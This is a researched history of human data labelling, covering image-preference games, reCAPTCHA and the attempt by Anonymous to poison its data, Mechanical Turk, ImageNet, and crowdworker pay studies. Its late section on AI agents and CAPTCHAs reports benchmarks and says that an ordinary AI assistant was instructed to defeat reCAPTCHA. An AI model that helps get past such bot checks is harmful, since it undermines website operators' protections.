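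Random clicking was harder to stop. Two players who click at random on *k* images match with probability 1/*k* and earn *k* points when they do, so they average one point a round however many images there are. A person would gain little this way. Games averaged about ten rounds, which at the usual rate of agreement were worth fewer than 20 points. But two programs clicking once a second could earn an average of about 100 points in less than two minutes.

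Microsoft used three further defences against such programs. Players occasionally had to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is easy for people and hard for software. The site also recorded how players used the game and ran a bot-detection algorithm on the records. Finally, the designers mixed in test queries, which they called honeypots, for which a person had confirmed that one image was obviously the best. If a player chose a different image, the system flagged that player as a possible cheat.

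A program that picks at random from three images has a 1 in 3 chance of passing a test question, but only a 1 in 243 chance of passing five in a row. Test questions can also catch a bored human, who could easily pass a CAPTCHA. They are less useful against someone who takes care over obvious choices and rushes the close ones, because a fair test question must have an obvious answer. Bennett and colleagues did not report how many cheats each defence caught.

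### Turning choices into scores

Ranking a query's images by the share of rounds each one won is the simplest method, but it is unfair to images that often faced strong rivals, and Picture This deliberately matched images of similar quality. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis of reward models, accounts for the strength of each image's rivals. The statisticians Bradley and Terry published it in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had described the same idea in 1929 for ranking chess players, and the Elo ratings used in chess today are a special case of it.

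Give each image *i* a positive strength wᵢ, and assume that the odds of *i* beating *j* are wᵢ to wⱼ. The probability is then

P(i beats j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

Now write each strength as a power of e, so that wᵢ = e^(sᵢ). The score sᵢ can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(sᵢ) gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change any of the predictions.

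Suppose that for "microphone" a clear studio photograph, A, has a score of 1.5 and a picture of a singer on stage, B, has 0.4. The gap is 1.1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1.1)) is 0.75, so the model predicts that 75% of players will prefer A to B. If a third image, C, scores −0.7, the gap between B and C is also 1.1, so 75% should prefer B to C. The gap between A and C is 2.2, so 90% should prefer A to C. The model can make this last prediction even if no player has compared A with C.

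In practice the scores have to be estimated from the choices. Bennett and colleagues showed that this can be done with ordinary logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through the logistic function. Here, each image has its own column and each comparison is a row, with 1 in the column of whichever image comes first in the list, −1 in the column of the other, and 0 everywhere else. The outcome is 1 if the image marked 1 won and 0 if it lost.

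| Result | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C beats B | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| A beats C | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

If the weights are the scores, the total for the top row is 1 × s(A) − 1 × s(B), which is the gap between scores in the Bradley–Terry model, so fitting the weights fits the scores. Logistic regression usually adds a constant to the total, but here the constant has to be left out because it would favour whichever image happened to be marked 1.

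A common way to fit the scores is to adjust them slightly after each comparison, in proportion to the prediction's error. If the model gives A a 75% chance and A wins, A's score rises and B's falls by 0.25 of a step. If B wins, they move the other way by 0.75 of a step. When A wins 75 comparisons out of 100, its total rise (75 × 0.25) equals its total fall (25 × 0.75), so the gap settles where the prediction matches the players' choices. The score of an image that won every comparison would keep rising forever, so Bennett and colleagues added a penalty that pulls scores towards zero.

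A reward model computes its scores from the text of a reply, so it can score replies that nobody has compared. The model for Picture This had a separate score for each image and could not score new images.

A single score also doesn't show why people disagreed. If 60% of players who see the query "jaguar" want the car and 40% want the animal, the fitted scores for a good picture of each differ by only about 0.4, the same as if everyone found the two pictures almost equally good. A search engine might want to show both cars and animals when players want different things, but the scores don't distinguish the two cases.

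### How well the rankings worked

Partners agreed in 49% of two-player rounds, compared with the 28% that Bennett and colleagues would have expected from random clicking. With 28% as the chance rate, kappa is about 0.29. This looks low, but the 49% depends partly on the rules, because the game became harder after every agreement and easier after every disagreement, which tends to push the rate towards one half. The difference from random clicking is better evidence that players were looking at the pictures.

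Bennett and colleagues mainly tested whether one group's choices could predict another's. Microsoft ran the game on two servers and permanently assigned each signed-in player to one of them. The researchers fitted their models to the choices from one server and used them to predict those from the other, counting only rounds in which both partners had agreed. As a baseline, they predicted that players would pick whichever image Live Image Search ranked highest. The Bradley–Terry model made about a third as many errors as this baseline, and about 40% as many when fitted to only the first week of data.

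This shows that players agreed on which images were best and that the search engine's ranking did not capture their preferences well. However, the comparison favours the game because both groups played under the same rules. If the time limit led everyone to choose bright, simple pictures, a model that had learned this habit would predict the second group's choices very well, but searchers with more time might choose differently.

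Editors had already graded images for 60 of the queries on a five-point scale, and their grades provide a check from outside the game. Across 27,299 pairs of images that the editors had graded differently, the Bradley–Terry ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.67 with their judgments. Bennett and colleagues describe tau as the percentage of pairs in the correct order, which would make the agreement 67%, compared with 50% for a random order. Tau is more commonly defined as the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of wrongly ordered ones. Under that definition, 0.67 would mean that about 84% of pairs were in the right order.

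They concluded that the game's rankings were consistent with the editors' and added that, where the two differed, the game's often seemed better because an editor had not understood the query, though they called this impression anecdotal. The figure of 0.67 is hard to judge without knowing how often two editors agree with each other.

### Keeping the disagreements

The ESP game stored a word only when two players matched on it. Bennett and colleagues tested whether the same filter was useful for preferences by training each model twice, once on the rounds in which partners agreed and once on all the human choices. Every model did better with all the choices, even though the test included only agreements. The Bradley–Terry model's errors fell from 34.5% to 33.4% of the search engine's total.

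The gain is small, but discarding data would have been worthwhile only if it improved the results. The filter removed more than half of the choices. Many of the removed choices were probably sensible judgments about images of similar quality, and because the images were shuffled, careless clicks would mostly have cancelled out. Some of the extra data came from people playing against the program, so the improvement cannot be credited entirely to disagreements between humans.

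Filtering also exaggerates the strength of a preference. Suppose again that 60% of players prefer one of two images. If partners choose independently, both pick the favourite in 36% of rounds and both pick the other in 16%, so the favourite wins 36 out of every 52 rounds that pass the filter, or 69%. This doubles the gap between the images' Bradley–Terry scores without changing their order. A designer can avoid this by rewarding players for agreement but keeping all their answers, including those from rounds where they disagree.

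### Quick answers about long texts

*Thumbs-Up* (Dasdan, Drome and Kolay, 2009) describes a game at Yahoo for ranking web pages in the same way. Two players saw a query and pictures of two web pages, and scored if they chose the same page as more relevant. They could enlarge the pictures and had 60 seconds to decide. In a week, 52 people from Yahoo's search team played 1,223 games covering 20 queries.

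Dasdan and colleagues tested the resulting rankings against professional judges' grades, using a measure that gives more weight to pages near the top. A ranking based only on the players' choices came within 1% of a major search engine's score. Their best version beat the engine by up to 8%, but its formula also used how much swapping two pages would change the judges' grades. Because that version drew on some of the information it was tested against, the ranking based only on the players' choices is the fairer guide.

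The players spent slightly less than 15 seconds on each game. Dasdan and colleagues took their statistics as a sign that the game was fun and challenging. Bennett and colleagues, who were considering a similar extension of Picture This, worried that any game in which time is valuable encourages quick decisions. They thought this did little harm with images, which people can usually compare without detailed study, but a document may need careful reading before anyone can judge its relevance.

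Park, Ryu and colleagues (2010), in *A Game-based Evaluation Method for Subjective Tasks Involving Text Content Analysis*, tried to limit this problem in a game about advertisements. Players had five minutes to read a news article and sort up to 12 advertisements by their relevance to it, choosing as they thought other people would. The software discarded any game that ended within ten seconds, on the assumption that nobody could read the article and choose sensibly that quickly. A player who read only the headline and spent half a minute sorting the advertisements by title would still have passed this check.

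## reCAPTCHA: labelling as the price of entry, from 2007

Games produce labels only while people want to play them. In May 2007, von Ahn's group at Carnegie Mellon released reCAPTCHA, which used work that websites already required of people. To open an email account or buy concert tickets, visitors often had to pass a CAPTCHA (Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart) by typing the letters in a distorted image. Carnegie Mellon's launch announcement quoted von Ahn's estimate that people solved at least 60 million CAPTCHAs a day at about ten seconds each, which comes to more than 150,000 hours. The letters in these CAPTCHAs were random, so the answers had no further use.

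The new system, reCAPTCHA, showed words from scanned books and newspapers instead. Digitisation projects relied on optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns a picture of a page into searchable text. It failed on about a fifth of the words in older prints with faded ink.

### A known word and an unknown one

A website cannot mark a visitor's answer to a word that nobody has yet read. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues (2008), in *reCAPTCHA*, explained in the journal Science how they got round this:

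1. Two OCR programs read each page. If they disagree about a word, or if the word is not in an English dictionary, the system sends it to people.
2. The server pairs this unknown word with a control word, whose answer it already has. It distorts both and shows them in random order.
3. The visitor types both words. If the control word is right, the visitor gets in and the server records the other answer as a guess.
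4. Other visitors see the same unknown word with different control words. Each person's guess counts as one vote and each OCR program's as half a vote. The server accepts a reading once it has at least 2.5 votes.

Suppose the unknown word is "morning", and the two programs have read it as "moming" and "rnorning". The votes might then build up as follows:

| Answer received | morning | mourning | moming | rnorning |
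|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two OCR programs | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First visitor: "morning" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second visitor: "mourning" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third visitor: "morning" | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fourth visitor: "morning" | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The fourth visitor's answer decides the reading. If one of the programs had read "morning" correctly, two matching visitors would have been enough. The two programs' readings together count as only one vote, so no reading is accepted unless at least two people give it. When the first three visitors agree with each other and with neither program, the word also becomes a control word for later visitors, which is how the system kept renewing its supply of test questions.

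Two visitors were enough for 68% of words, and only 4% needed six or more, including words the server discarded as unreadable because six visitors had asked for a different pair.

To measure accuracy, von Ahn and colleagues had two professionals transcribe 50 New York Times articles from five years between 1860 and 1970. The system made 216 errors in 24,080 words, an accuracy of 99.1%, compared with 83.5% for standard OCR. The professionals' transcripts originally contained 189 errors. The 99.1% covers every word in the articles, including the majority that the software read unaided, so it somewhat overstates the visitors' accuracy. If about a quarter of the words were sent to people, as von Ahn and colleagues found for books, and every error was in those words, the accuracy on them would still be about 96%. The 99.1% also includes the effect of a final step that corrected predictable human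 mistakes, which voting cannot remove because many people make the same ones.

In its first year, reCAPTCHA collected 1.2 billion solved CAPTCHAs and deciphered over 440 million words, which von Ahn and colleagues estimated to be equivalent to 17,600 books. By then it was handling more than 4 million words a day, which they estimated would otherwise require more than 1,500 full-time typists.

### Why visitors typed both words

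The control word is a test question. A requester who pays for labels must also pay for answers to test questions, but a website protected by a CAPTCHA needed a test anyway. Visitors also spent no more time than on a conventional CAPTCHA. In a trial with 1,000 people in each group, a reCAPTCHA took 13.06 seconds on average and a conventional seven-letter CAPTCHA took 13.51, a difference that was not statistically significant.

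Visitors got in by typing the control word correctly, whatever they typed for the unknown word, so they had a reason to transcribe both only while they could not tell which was which. Suppose a challenge takes two seconds to load and each word takes six seconds to type. An honest visitor gets through in 14 seconds. Someone who types only one word spends eight seconds on each attempt, and if they pick the control word half the time, they need two attempts on average, or 16 seconds. Skipping a word saves time only for a visitor who can pick out the control word more than 57% of the time.

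In April 2009, members of Anonymous, a loose group that gathered around the message board 4chan, were rigging Time magazine's online poll of the world's most influential people with programs that cast thousands of votes a minute. They put 4chan's founder, known as moot, in first place and arranged the other candidates so that the initials of the top 21 spelled "marblecake, also the game". Time then added reCAPTCHA to the poll. Within a couple of hours, according to the blog post *The Time Empire Strikes Back* (2009), the message had become "mablre caelakosteghamm".

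A later post on the same blog, *moot wins, Time Inc. loses*, says that members of the group next wrote software to read the words, but gave up after a few days. They then tried to poison the database by typing the control word correctly and entering the same obscenity for every unknown word. If the server accepted the obscenity often enough, a program could get through by typing it each time.

When that failed as well, they voted by hand. They wrote a guide to spotting the control word from its appearance and the kind of word it was, and typed only that one. If both words looked like controls, or neither did, the guide's advice was to type both, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. According to the post, this method doubled their speed. A core team of about a dozen, some of whom spent more than 40 hours on it, restored the message before Time published the results.

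One likely reason the two words looked different is the rule for choosing controls. A word became a control only after three people in a row had read it the same way, so control words were legible, while the unknown words included smudges and fragments.

reCAPTCHA had worked as a barrier to programs. Its support team, replying to Scott C (2009) in the forum discussion *Time.com Hack of reCAPTCHA*, put the attackers' total at tens of millions of votes before Time added the test and about 200,000 afterwards. The test checked only that a visitor was human, so it could not stop people who were willing to type the answers.

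### What protected the data

In their 2008 paper, von Ahn and colleagues had called poisoning infeasible because an attacker guessing three different control words at random would succeed about once in 10¹⁵ tries. That calculation did not apply to Anonymous, whose members could read the control words.

The volume of other people's answers protected the data. Von Ahn told the blog that reCAPTCHA served more than 400 million challenges a week and gave each word to several random users. The 200,000 submissions would have been 0.05% of one week's traffic. No OCR program would have read a scanned word as the obscenity, so the obscenity needed three human votes to be accepted. Even if all of those submissions had contained it, the chance that the first three people to see a given word all belonged to the campaign would have been about 1 in 8 billion. Von Ahn said that the attackers would have needed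 at least 100 times as many submissions to make any progress. They would then have supplied about 5% of the answers, and the chance would have risen to roughly 1 in 8,000.

The ESP game's random pairing gave similar protection, but with a threshold of one, two accomplices who were paired together could store a false label. In reCAPTCHA, three accomplices had to be given the same word, and they could not choose which word they got. Visitors who skipped the unknown word or typed nonsense did even less harm, because their answers would rarely match anyone else's and so delayed the word's transcription without corrupting it.

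### From books to street numbers and image grids

Google bought reCAPTCHA in September 2009, when the service protected more than 100,000 websites. Von Ahn and Cathcart (2009) announced in *Teaching computers to read* that visitors' typing would improve Google's scanning of books and newspapers.

Google's account of the next kind of challenge was less consistent. In March 2012, some visitors began to see characters from Street View, Google's street-level photographs. Softpedia's *Google is experimenting with human-powered street address discovery* (2012) quoted Google calling this an experiment. A spokesperson told InfoWorld, in a story carried by MacSurfer, that Google did not intend to turn users into data-entry workers who filled gaps in Street View. Two years later, SlashGear's *Street View And reCAPTCHA Teams Create Puzzle-Solving Algorithm* reported that Google had used the answers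 to match photographs to addresses and make its maps more precise.

It is harder to establish whether the answers also trained Google's neural networks. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) describes work with tens of millions of transcribed street numbers. The researchers belonged to Google's Street View and reCAPTCHA teams, so reCAPTCHA users are an obvious possible source of the transcriptions, but the description of the dataset does not identify the transcribers. Their network read 91% of the numbers correctly, and a similar one read the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text with 99.8% accuracy.

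Because of that result, Google stopped relying on distorted text. Shet (2014) cited it in *Are you a robot?* when Google introduced a version that asked most visitors only to tick a box. Software judged whether they were human from their behaviour before, during and after the click. Visitors it was unsure about might have to pick out the pictures of, say, cats or turkeys from a grid. A third version, introduced in 2018, gave each visitor a score and let the website decide how to use it.

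Shet's announcement called the picture-grid task a classic computer-vision problem but did not mention training, though many people assume that Google used the resulting labels to train image-recognition models. In *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) concluded that the true purpose of the second version was to obtain free image labels and tracking cookies, which follow people's browsing for advertisers. They argued that Google's choice made little sense as security because researchers had already beaten the common image CAPTCHAs in 2010, while labelled images were worth money. This inference from motive does not show which models, if any, were trained on the answers.

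### The dispute over unpaid work

Searles and colleagues also produced the best-known estimate of the human cost, 819 million hours. They assumed 100 million challenges a day from 2009 to 2023, a figure based on a reCAPTCHA FAQ from 2010, and calculated the hours in two parts:

- **Distorted text, 2009–2014:** 183 billion challenges at 9.8 seconds each, or 497 million hours.
- **Checkboxes and image grids, 2014–2023:** 329 billion challenges at 3.53 seconds each, or 322 million hours.

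At $7.50 an hour, this comes to $6.1 billion in unpaid wages. The 3.53-second average comes from 9,141 challenges solved at the University of California, Irvine, by people who were mostly students and probably faster than the general public. Searles and colleagues regard the total as a lower bound, which is plausible for the later years. But the daily figure looks too high for the start, since von Ahn's 400 million a week in 2009 is about 57 million a day.

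The total measures time spent on reCAPTCHA, much of which produced no labels. About 80% of the later challenges were only a checkbox. At the 1.85 seconds the study measured for each, they took some 135 million hours. In the earlier period, roughly half the typing went into control words.

In January 2015, a Massachusetts woman, Rojas-Lozano, sued Google on behalf of everyone in her position. She had typed two words to open a Gmail account and alleged that Google had obtained free labour by not telling users that it profited from the second. Corley, the federal magistrate judge, dismissed the case without permission to amend the complaint in *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc* (2016). Corley found no allegation that the plaintiff would have refused to type the word had she known its purpose, and her lawyer admitted that he had never asked her. Corley also found no alleged facts suggesting that a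 reasonable consumer would expect payment for a few seconds of typing. In Corley's view, the plaintiff had not lost anything because Google profited, and she had received a free email account.

Corley also held that reCAPTCHA was neither a "good" nor a "service" under the California consumer law in question. *Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs* (2016), a legal commentary, pointed out that this leaves a third category of dealings between companies and customers, outside the usual rules. Corley weighed the few seconds one person spends, so the order did not address whether a company owes anything for hundreds of millions of hours collected a few seconds at a time. The order also concerned typed words, not image grids.

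The main defence of reCAPTCHA is that websites needed the check anyway. Von Ahn presented the project in 2007 as a way to use time people were already losing to such tests, and the timing trial supports him, because two scanned words took no longer than the test they replaced. reCAPTCHA compares less well with a test that uses a single control word. Rojas-Lozano argued that the second word was extra work that served no security purpose, and Anonymous had sped up considerably by leaving it out. But the system could not have replenished its supply of control words without asking people to read new ones.

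The defence also depends on the check keeping programs out. Searles and colleagues cite a 2020 attack that solved reCAPTCHA's image challenges 85% of the time, in 17.5 seconds on average, compared with 93% in 10.4 seconds for their own human participants. They concluded that the system offered no real security and that websites should stop using it. If they are right, the website's need for protection no longer justifies the time visitors spend on the challenges.

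### Machines that solve the challenges

General-purpose AI models have since improved quickly at these tests, though unevenly. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents, which are AI models that operate a web browser by themselves, on 20 kinds of modern puzzle. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, while the best agents solved around 40%, according to *CaptchaMind* (2026).

A year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on ten kinds of challenge. Four of the models read distorted text perfectly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall, averaging 90% across the ten kinds, but it scored only 62% on harder versions of five of them. The two benchmarks use different puzzles, so the gap between 40% and 90% is only a rough measure of progress.

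Song and colleagues then also checked how the model had solved the puzzle, such as whether its clicks and drags were consistent with the task. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped to 23.8% on the eight kinds of puzzle that supported this check, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45%. The researchers simulated these challenges and used their own rules, and the companies have since released stronger models.

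Results against working websites are also mixed. *Broken Gates* (2026) found that agents running on cloud services often solved image grids and simple to medium puzzles, but still failed on harder ones from hCaptcha, a rival to reCAPTCHA. Models often described the right target and then clicked slightly outside it. In September 2026, *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) discussed a transcript in which one of Anthropic's most capable models kept reconsidering which shape was the odd one out until the challenge expired. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reported the same failure. That month, however, *Robot Visions* (2026) showed that someone with no technical skill could defeat reCAPTCHA by instructing an ordinary AI assistant in plain language.

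Von Ahn's group considered a CAPTCHA broken if a program could pass it even 5% of the time, because a program can keep trying. They also expected some benefit if a program beat reCAPTCHA. Control words made up about 4% of the words in scanned books, so a program that could read half of them would improve OCR accuracy by about two percentage points. But if machines can read the words, there is no need to ask visitors to read them.

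It also weakens the vote. In 2008, a correct control word was good evidence that a person had typed the other word too. Now three correct control words may come from three copies of the same model, which could all misread a smudge the same way and give the server three matching votes for the wrong word.

Machines can also take over the labelling. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a solver that pairs a fast, specialised image detector with a slower general model. When the detector's confidence is low, the general model answers, and its answer becomes a training label for the detector. The abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, reports 85.4% accuracy for the two together. The detector started with some training, but it learned new categories from the general model's answers without human labelling, typically after one or two encounters. In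 a simulated year of attacks on the detector, a general model that was right only about 70% of the time helped it recover as well as one that was always right would have. Website operators can still look for programs by checking how a visitor moves and clicks, but those checks do not help transcribe smudged words.

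## Mechanical Turk and ImageNet: labels bought by the piece, 2005–2018

On 2 November 2005, Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a market where programmers could buy answers to small questions for a few cents each. People who paid for labels could ask for almost anything, whereas game designers could only use questions that were fun to answer, and website owners could not ask visitors for much more than ten seconds of typing.

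Amazon first wanted this kind of labour for its own catalogue, which contained many duplicate listings that a person could spot at a glance but software could not reliably find. *The Human API*, KubeDojo's history of Mechanical Turk, traces the service to a patent that three Amazon inventors filed in 2001. Their design let a program send a comparison to a person and specify the required accuracy, time limit and maximum cost. Mechanical Turk is named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a person hidden inside, and Amazon advertised the service as "Artificial Artificial Intelligence".

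### What the rules reward

A requester writes the instructions, sets a price and chooses how many different workers should answer each item. A program can post the questions and collect the answers, so posting ten thousand questions takes little more effort than posting ten. Workers choose tasks from a list and submit their answers, and the requester approves or rejects each submission. The requester pays the advertised price for approved work, sometimes with a bonus, and nothing for rejected work. A rejection also lowers the worker's approval rating, the share of past submissions that requesters have accepted. Many requesters admit only workers with a rating above 90%, so a worker whose submission is rejected can lose future work as well as a few cents.

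A fixed price per task rewards speed. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) point out in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* that a worker who has done just enough to be paid is better off starting the next task than improving the last one. Mao, Kamar and colleagues also warn in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* that payment per task may lead workers to sacrifice accuracy for speed.

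Nobody pays workers for reading instructions, so they look for jobs with many similar items, which they can do after learning the task once. Chilton, Horton and colleagues (2010), in *Task Search in a Human Computation Market*, studied these choices by recording how quickly tasks disappeared from the listings and by surveying workers. Workers most often sorted the list by newest, and second most often by the number of tasks available. Some requesters therefore kept adding tasks to old jobs to make the jobs look new.

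The right to reject work lets requesters avoid paying people who click at random. But requesters already have the answers when they decide whether to pay, so a dishonest one can reject good work and still use it. Amazon tracked each worker's approval rate but had no equivalent rating for requesters, though it could ban requesters who repeatedly cheated workers.

### Five language tasks for $25.82

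Language researchers were early customers, because they needed large amounts of annotated text, and trained annotators were slow and expensive. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested whether untrained workers could do this work. They chose five tasks that experts had already labelled and bought ten answers for every item.

| Task | Labels | Cost | Ten workers combined | Comparison |
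|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score the emotions in a headline | 7,000 | $2.00 | correlation of 0.69 with experts | one expert: 0.60 |
| Score how similar two words are | 300 | $0.20 | correlation of 0.952 with earlier scores | an earlier study: 0.958 |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 8,000 | $8.00 | 89.7% correct | experts agreed on 91–96% |
| Decide which of two events came first | 4,620 | $13.86 | 94% correct | none available |
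| Choose the meaning of "president" | 1,770 | $1.76 | 99.4% correct | best program: 98% |

The emotion task shows how combining several workers' scores made up for their lack of training. Workers scored 100 headlines from 0 to 100 for each of six emotions, and from −100 to 100 for how negative or positive they were. Snow and colleagues compared these scores with those of six experts using correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. A single worker had an average correlation of 0.43 with the experts, while a single expert had an average of 0.60 with the others. Averaging four workers' scores raised their correlation with the experts to 0.61.

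Matching one expert took four workers on average. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten workers together did not match one expert.

Matching an expert was also easier than it sounds, because the experts often disagreed. Their correlation with each other was only 0.46 on both anger and surprise. The comparison set the averaged scores of several workers against those of one expert. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, so four experts would probably have beaten one expert too. Price was a stronger argument for using the workers. A dollar bought 3,500 of their emotion scores, which Snow and colleagues counted as at least 875 scores of expert quality.

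On the "president" task, the workers' majority vote differed from the expert label for only one of the 177 examples. The experts had wrongly labeled the president of Egypt as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers disagreed.

Snow and colleagues then used the emotion scores to train simple programs, which they tested on 900 other headlines. For five of the seven scores, a program trained on one worker's answer per headline did better than one trained on a single expert's answers. They suggest that an expert's bias affects all of that expert's labels, whereas labels bought on the market mix the habits of several people. This fits Reidsma and Carletta's simulation, in which a model copied consistent mistakes but not random ones. However, none of the programs performed well. Even with all ten workers' answers, the average correlation with the experts was below 0.2.

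Accuracy varied widely between workers, and a few people did a large share of the labelling, so one careless worker among them could mislabel many items. Giving more weight to workers who had done well on items with known answers raised accuracy on the sentence task by about four percentage points. This was an early use of statistical models of worker error, which later became common.

The savings came largely from low pay. The word-similarity task paid two cents for 30 scores, so a worker who spent five seconds on each would have earned 48 cents an hour.

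### How ImageNet bought its labels

A team at Princeton University led by Fei-Fei Li used the market on a far larger scale. They wanted to illustrate most of the 80,000 noun meanings in the word database WordNet with 500 to 1,000 photographs each. According to *Where have we been?* (Fei-Fei and Deng, 2017), the team first planned to have undergraduates check the pictures. At two pictures a second, checking 10,000 candidates for each of 40,000 categories three times would have taken one person 19 years without a break, or more than 80 years of full-time work. The team also considered using software to help, but objected that a machine-made dataset could be no better than the best algorithms of the time.

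Mechanical Turk offered enough people to check the images. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) describe how they first collected candidates by searching several image search engines for each category's synonyms. To find more, they added the name of a broader category, as in "whippet dog", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave more than 10,000 candidates per category on average, but only about one search result in ten was correct. Workers then saw a set of candidates with a definition of the category and a link to Wikipedia, and picked out the images that contained the object.

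The workers had to recognise a category but not name it, which avoided the main weakness of the ESP game. Players of that game did best to type a general word such as "cat", but a worker asked whether a picture contained a Burmese cat had to consider the breed. Deng and colleagues found that the game's labels for mammals were concentrated at one middling level of detail, while ImageNet had many more at specific levels. The definition also settled which meaning of a word applied, whereas "bank" in the ESP game could have meant the side of a river or a financial institution.

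Specific questions are harder, and workers often disagreed about Burmese cats. Deng and colleagues therefore adjusted the number of votes to the category. They first had at least ten workers vote on each picture in a small sample, and used the results to calculate how likely a picture was to be correct after any combination of votes:

| Votes so far | Chance that it is a cat | Chance that it is a Burmese cat |
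|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 85% | 69% |
| 2 yes | 97% | 83% |
| 3 yes | 99% | 90% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 85% | 68% |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 46% | 49% |
| 1 no | 7% | 23% |

For the remaining pictures, the system kept buying votes until the chance that a picture matched its label reached a set threshold, so it spent more on pictures that were harder to judge. If the threshold were 95%, two yes votes would be enough to accept a picture as a cat, but even three would not be enough to accept it as a Burmese cat.

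The table also suggests that workers' mistakes were not independent. A picture with one no vote has a 23% chance of showing a Burmese cat, and adding a yes vote raises this to 49%, multiplying the odds by about 3.2. If every yes vote had the same effect, the chance would rise from 69% with one yes vote to 96% with three. The table gives 90% for three, perhaps because most people misjudge certain pictures. Because the table came from workers' votes, it could not reveal a mistake that nearly all of them made.

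Deng and colleagues asked a separate group of people to verify the pictures in 80 categories, drawn from every level of detail. On average, 99.7% of the pictures belonged in their category. This figure, known as precision, reflects how many wrong pictures got in, but not whether a category was the best description of a picture. Workers would have been right to accept a photograph of a dog on a sofa as either "dog" or "sofa", depending on which search had found it. Researchers who later studied ImageNet's label errors found that this caused trouble when programs had to choose a single category.

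ImageNet's first release, in 2009, had 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories. By the time labelling ended in April 2010, about 49,000 workers from 167 countries had sorted through more than 160 million candidates, and the finished collection held about 15 million pictures.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether the cleaning was worth paying for. A simple program that identified animals by finding the most similar pictures in the collection did better with the pictures that workers had approved than with the raw search results.

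An annual contest made the value of the labels much clearer. From 2010, research teams competed to classify pictures from part of ImageNet, and a program got a picture wrong if none of its five guesses was the right category. The best error rate fell from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016. The turning point came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, a type of program that many researchers had given up on. Much of the improvement came from neural networks and fast graphics chips, both of which Fei-Fei and Deng name. But these networks learned from more than a million labelled pictures, and ImageNet had shown that a university team could buy that many labels from strangers. Others later built similar collections for music, medical images, satellite photographs and three-dimensional shapes.

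### Does higher pay buy better labels?

In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested whether higher pay improved people's work on two tasks, and found that it did not make them more accurate in either. In the first, workers put images in the right order, and the pay varied from one cent to ten cents. Better-paid workers completed more tasks, but no more accurately. In the second, workers looked for words in a jumble of letters. They did more when they were paid than when they were not, but the amount of pay made no difference to how much they did or how well.

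Mason and Watts explained this as anchoring, the tendency to judge a number by the first one seen. Workers who were paid more said the job was worth more, but at every pay level they named a figure above what they had received, so higher pay did not make them feel well paid.

How workers were paid could still matter. In 2011, Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen compared 14 financial and social incentives on a task that involved classifying a website's content. Most made little difference. Yin and colleagues report that the exceptions were two schemes that tied a worker's pay to other workers' answers. One resembled the ESP game's scoring, but it threatened to penalise workers for disagreeing with others instead of awarding points for matching answers.

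Yin and colleagues tested bonuses for good work. Each worker did two tasks of the same kind, either clicking a moving target for three minutes or finding five differences between two pictures. Each task paid one cent, plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for more than 400 correct clicks or for finding all five differences. When both tasks carried the same bonus, its size did not measurably affect the quality of the work.

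Changing the bonus did affect performance. Compared with workers whose bonus stayed at 4 cents, those whose bonus rose from 4 cents to 32 improved by 49 more clicks, or 0.3 more differences, from the first task to the second. A cut from 32 cents to 4 had a larger effect, lowering performance by 64 clicks, or 0.76 differences, relative to workers who stayed at 32. This fits the anchoring explanation, in which workers judge the second bonus against the first. However, Yin and colleagues had excluded everyone who could not say afterwards whether the bonus had changed, about a fifth of their workers, so the results describe people who were paying attention to the money.

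### When bonuses work

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) ran a series of experiments that explain much of this disagreement. In the first, 1,000 workers proofread an article into which the researchers had inserted 20 spelling mistakes. Everyone was offered 50 cents, and some could also earn a $1 bonus by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Workers offered the bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers who weren't offered one.

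Workers who received the extra dollar unconditionally also found 1.3 more, which seems to contradict Mason and Watts. But paying everyone the dollar cost $1.50 per worker, compared with 97 cents when workers had to earn it.

Ho and colleagues then varied the size of the bonus. Five cents had little or no effect, while larger bonuses helped, with diminishing returns. The target mattered less. Asking workers to find 25% of the mistakes worked about as well as asking for 75%, although the evidence for the lower target was weaker. Asking for 100% brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up.

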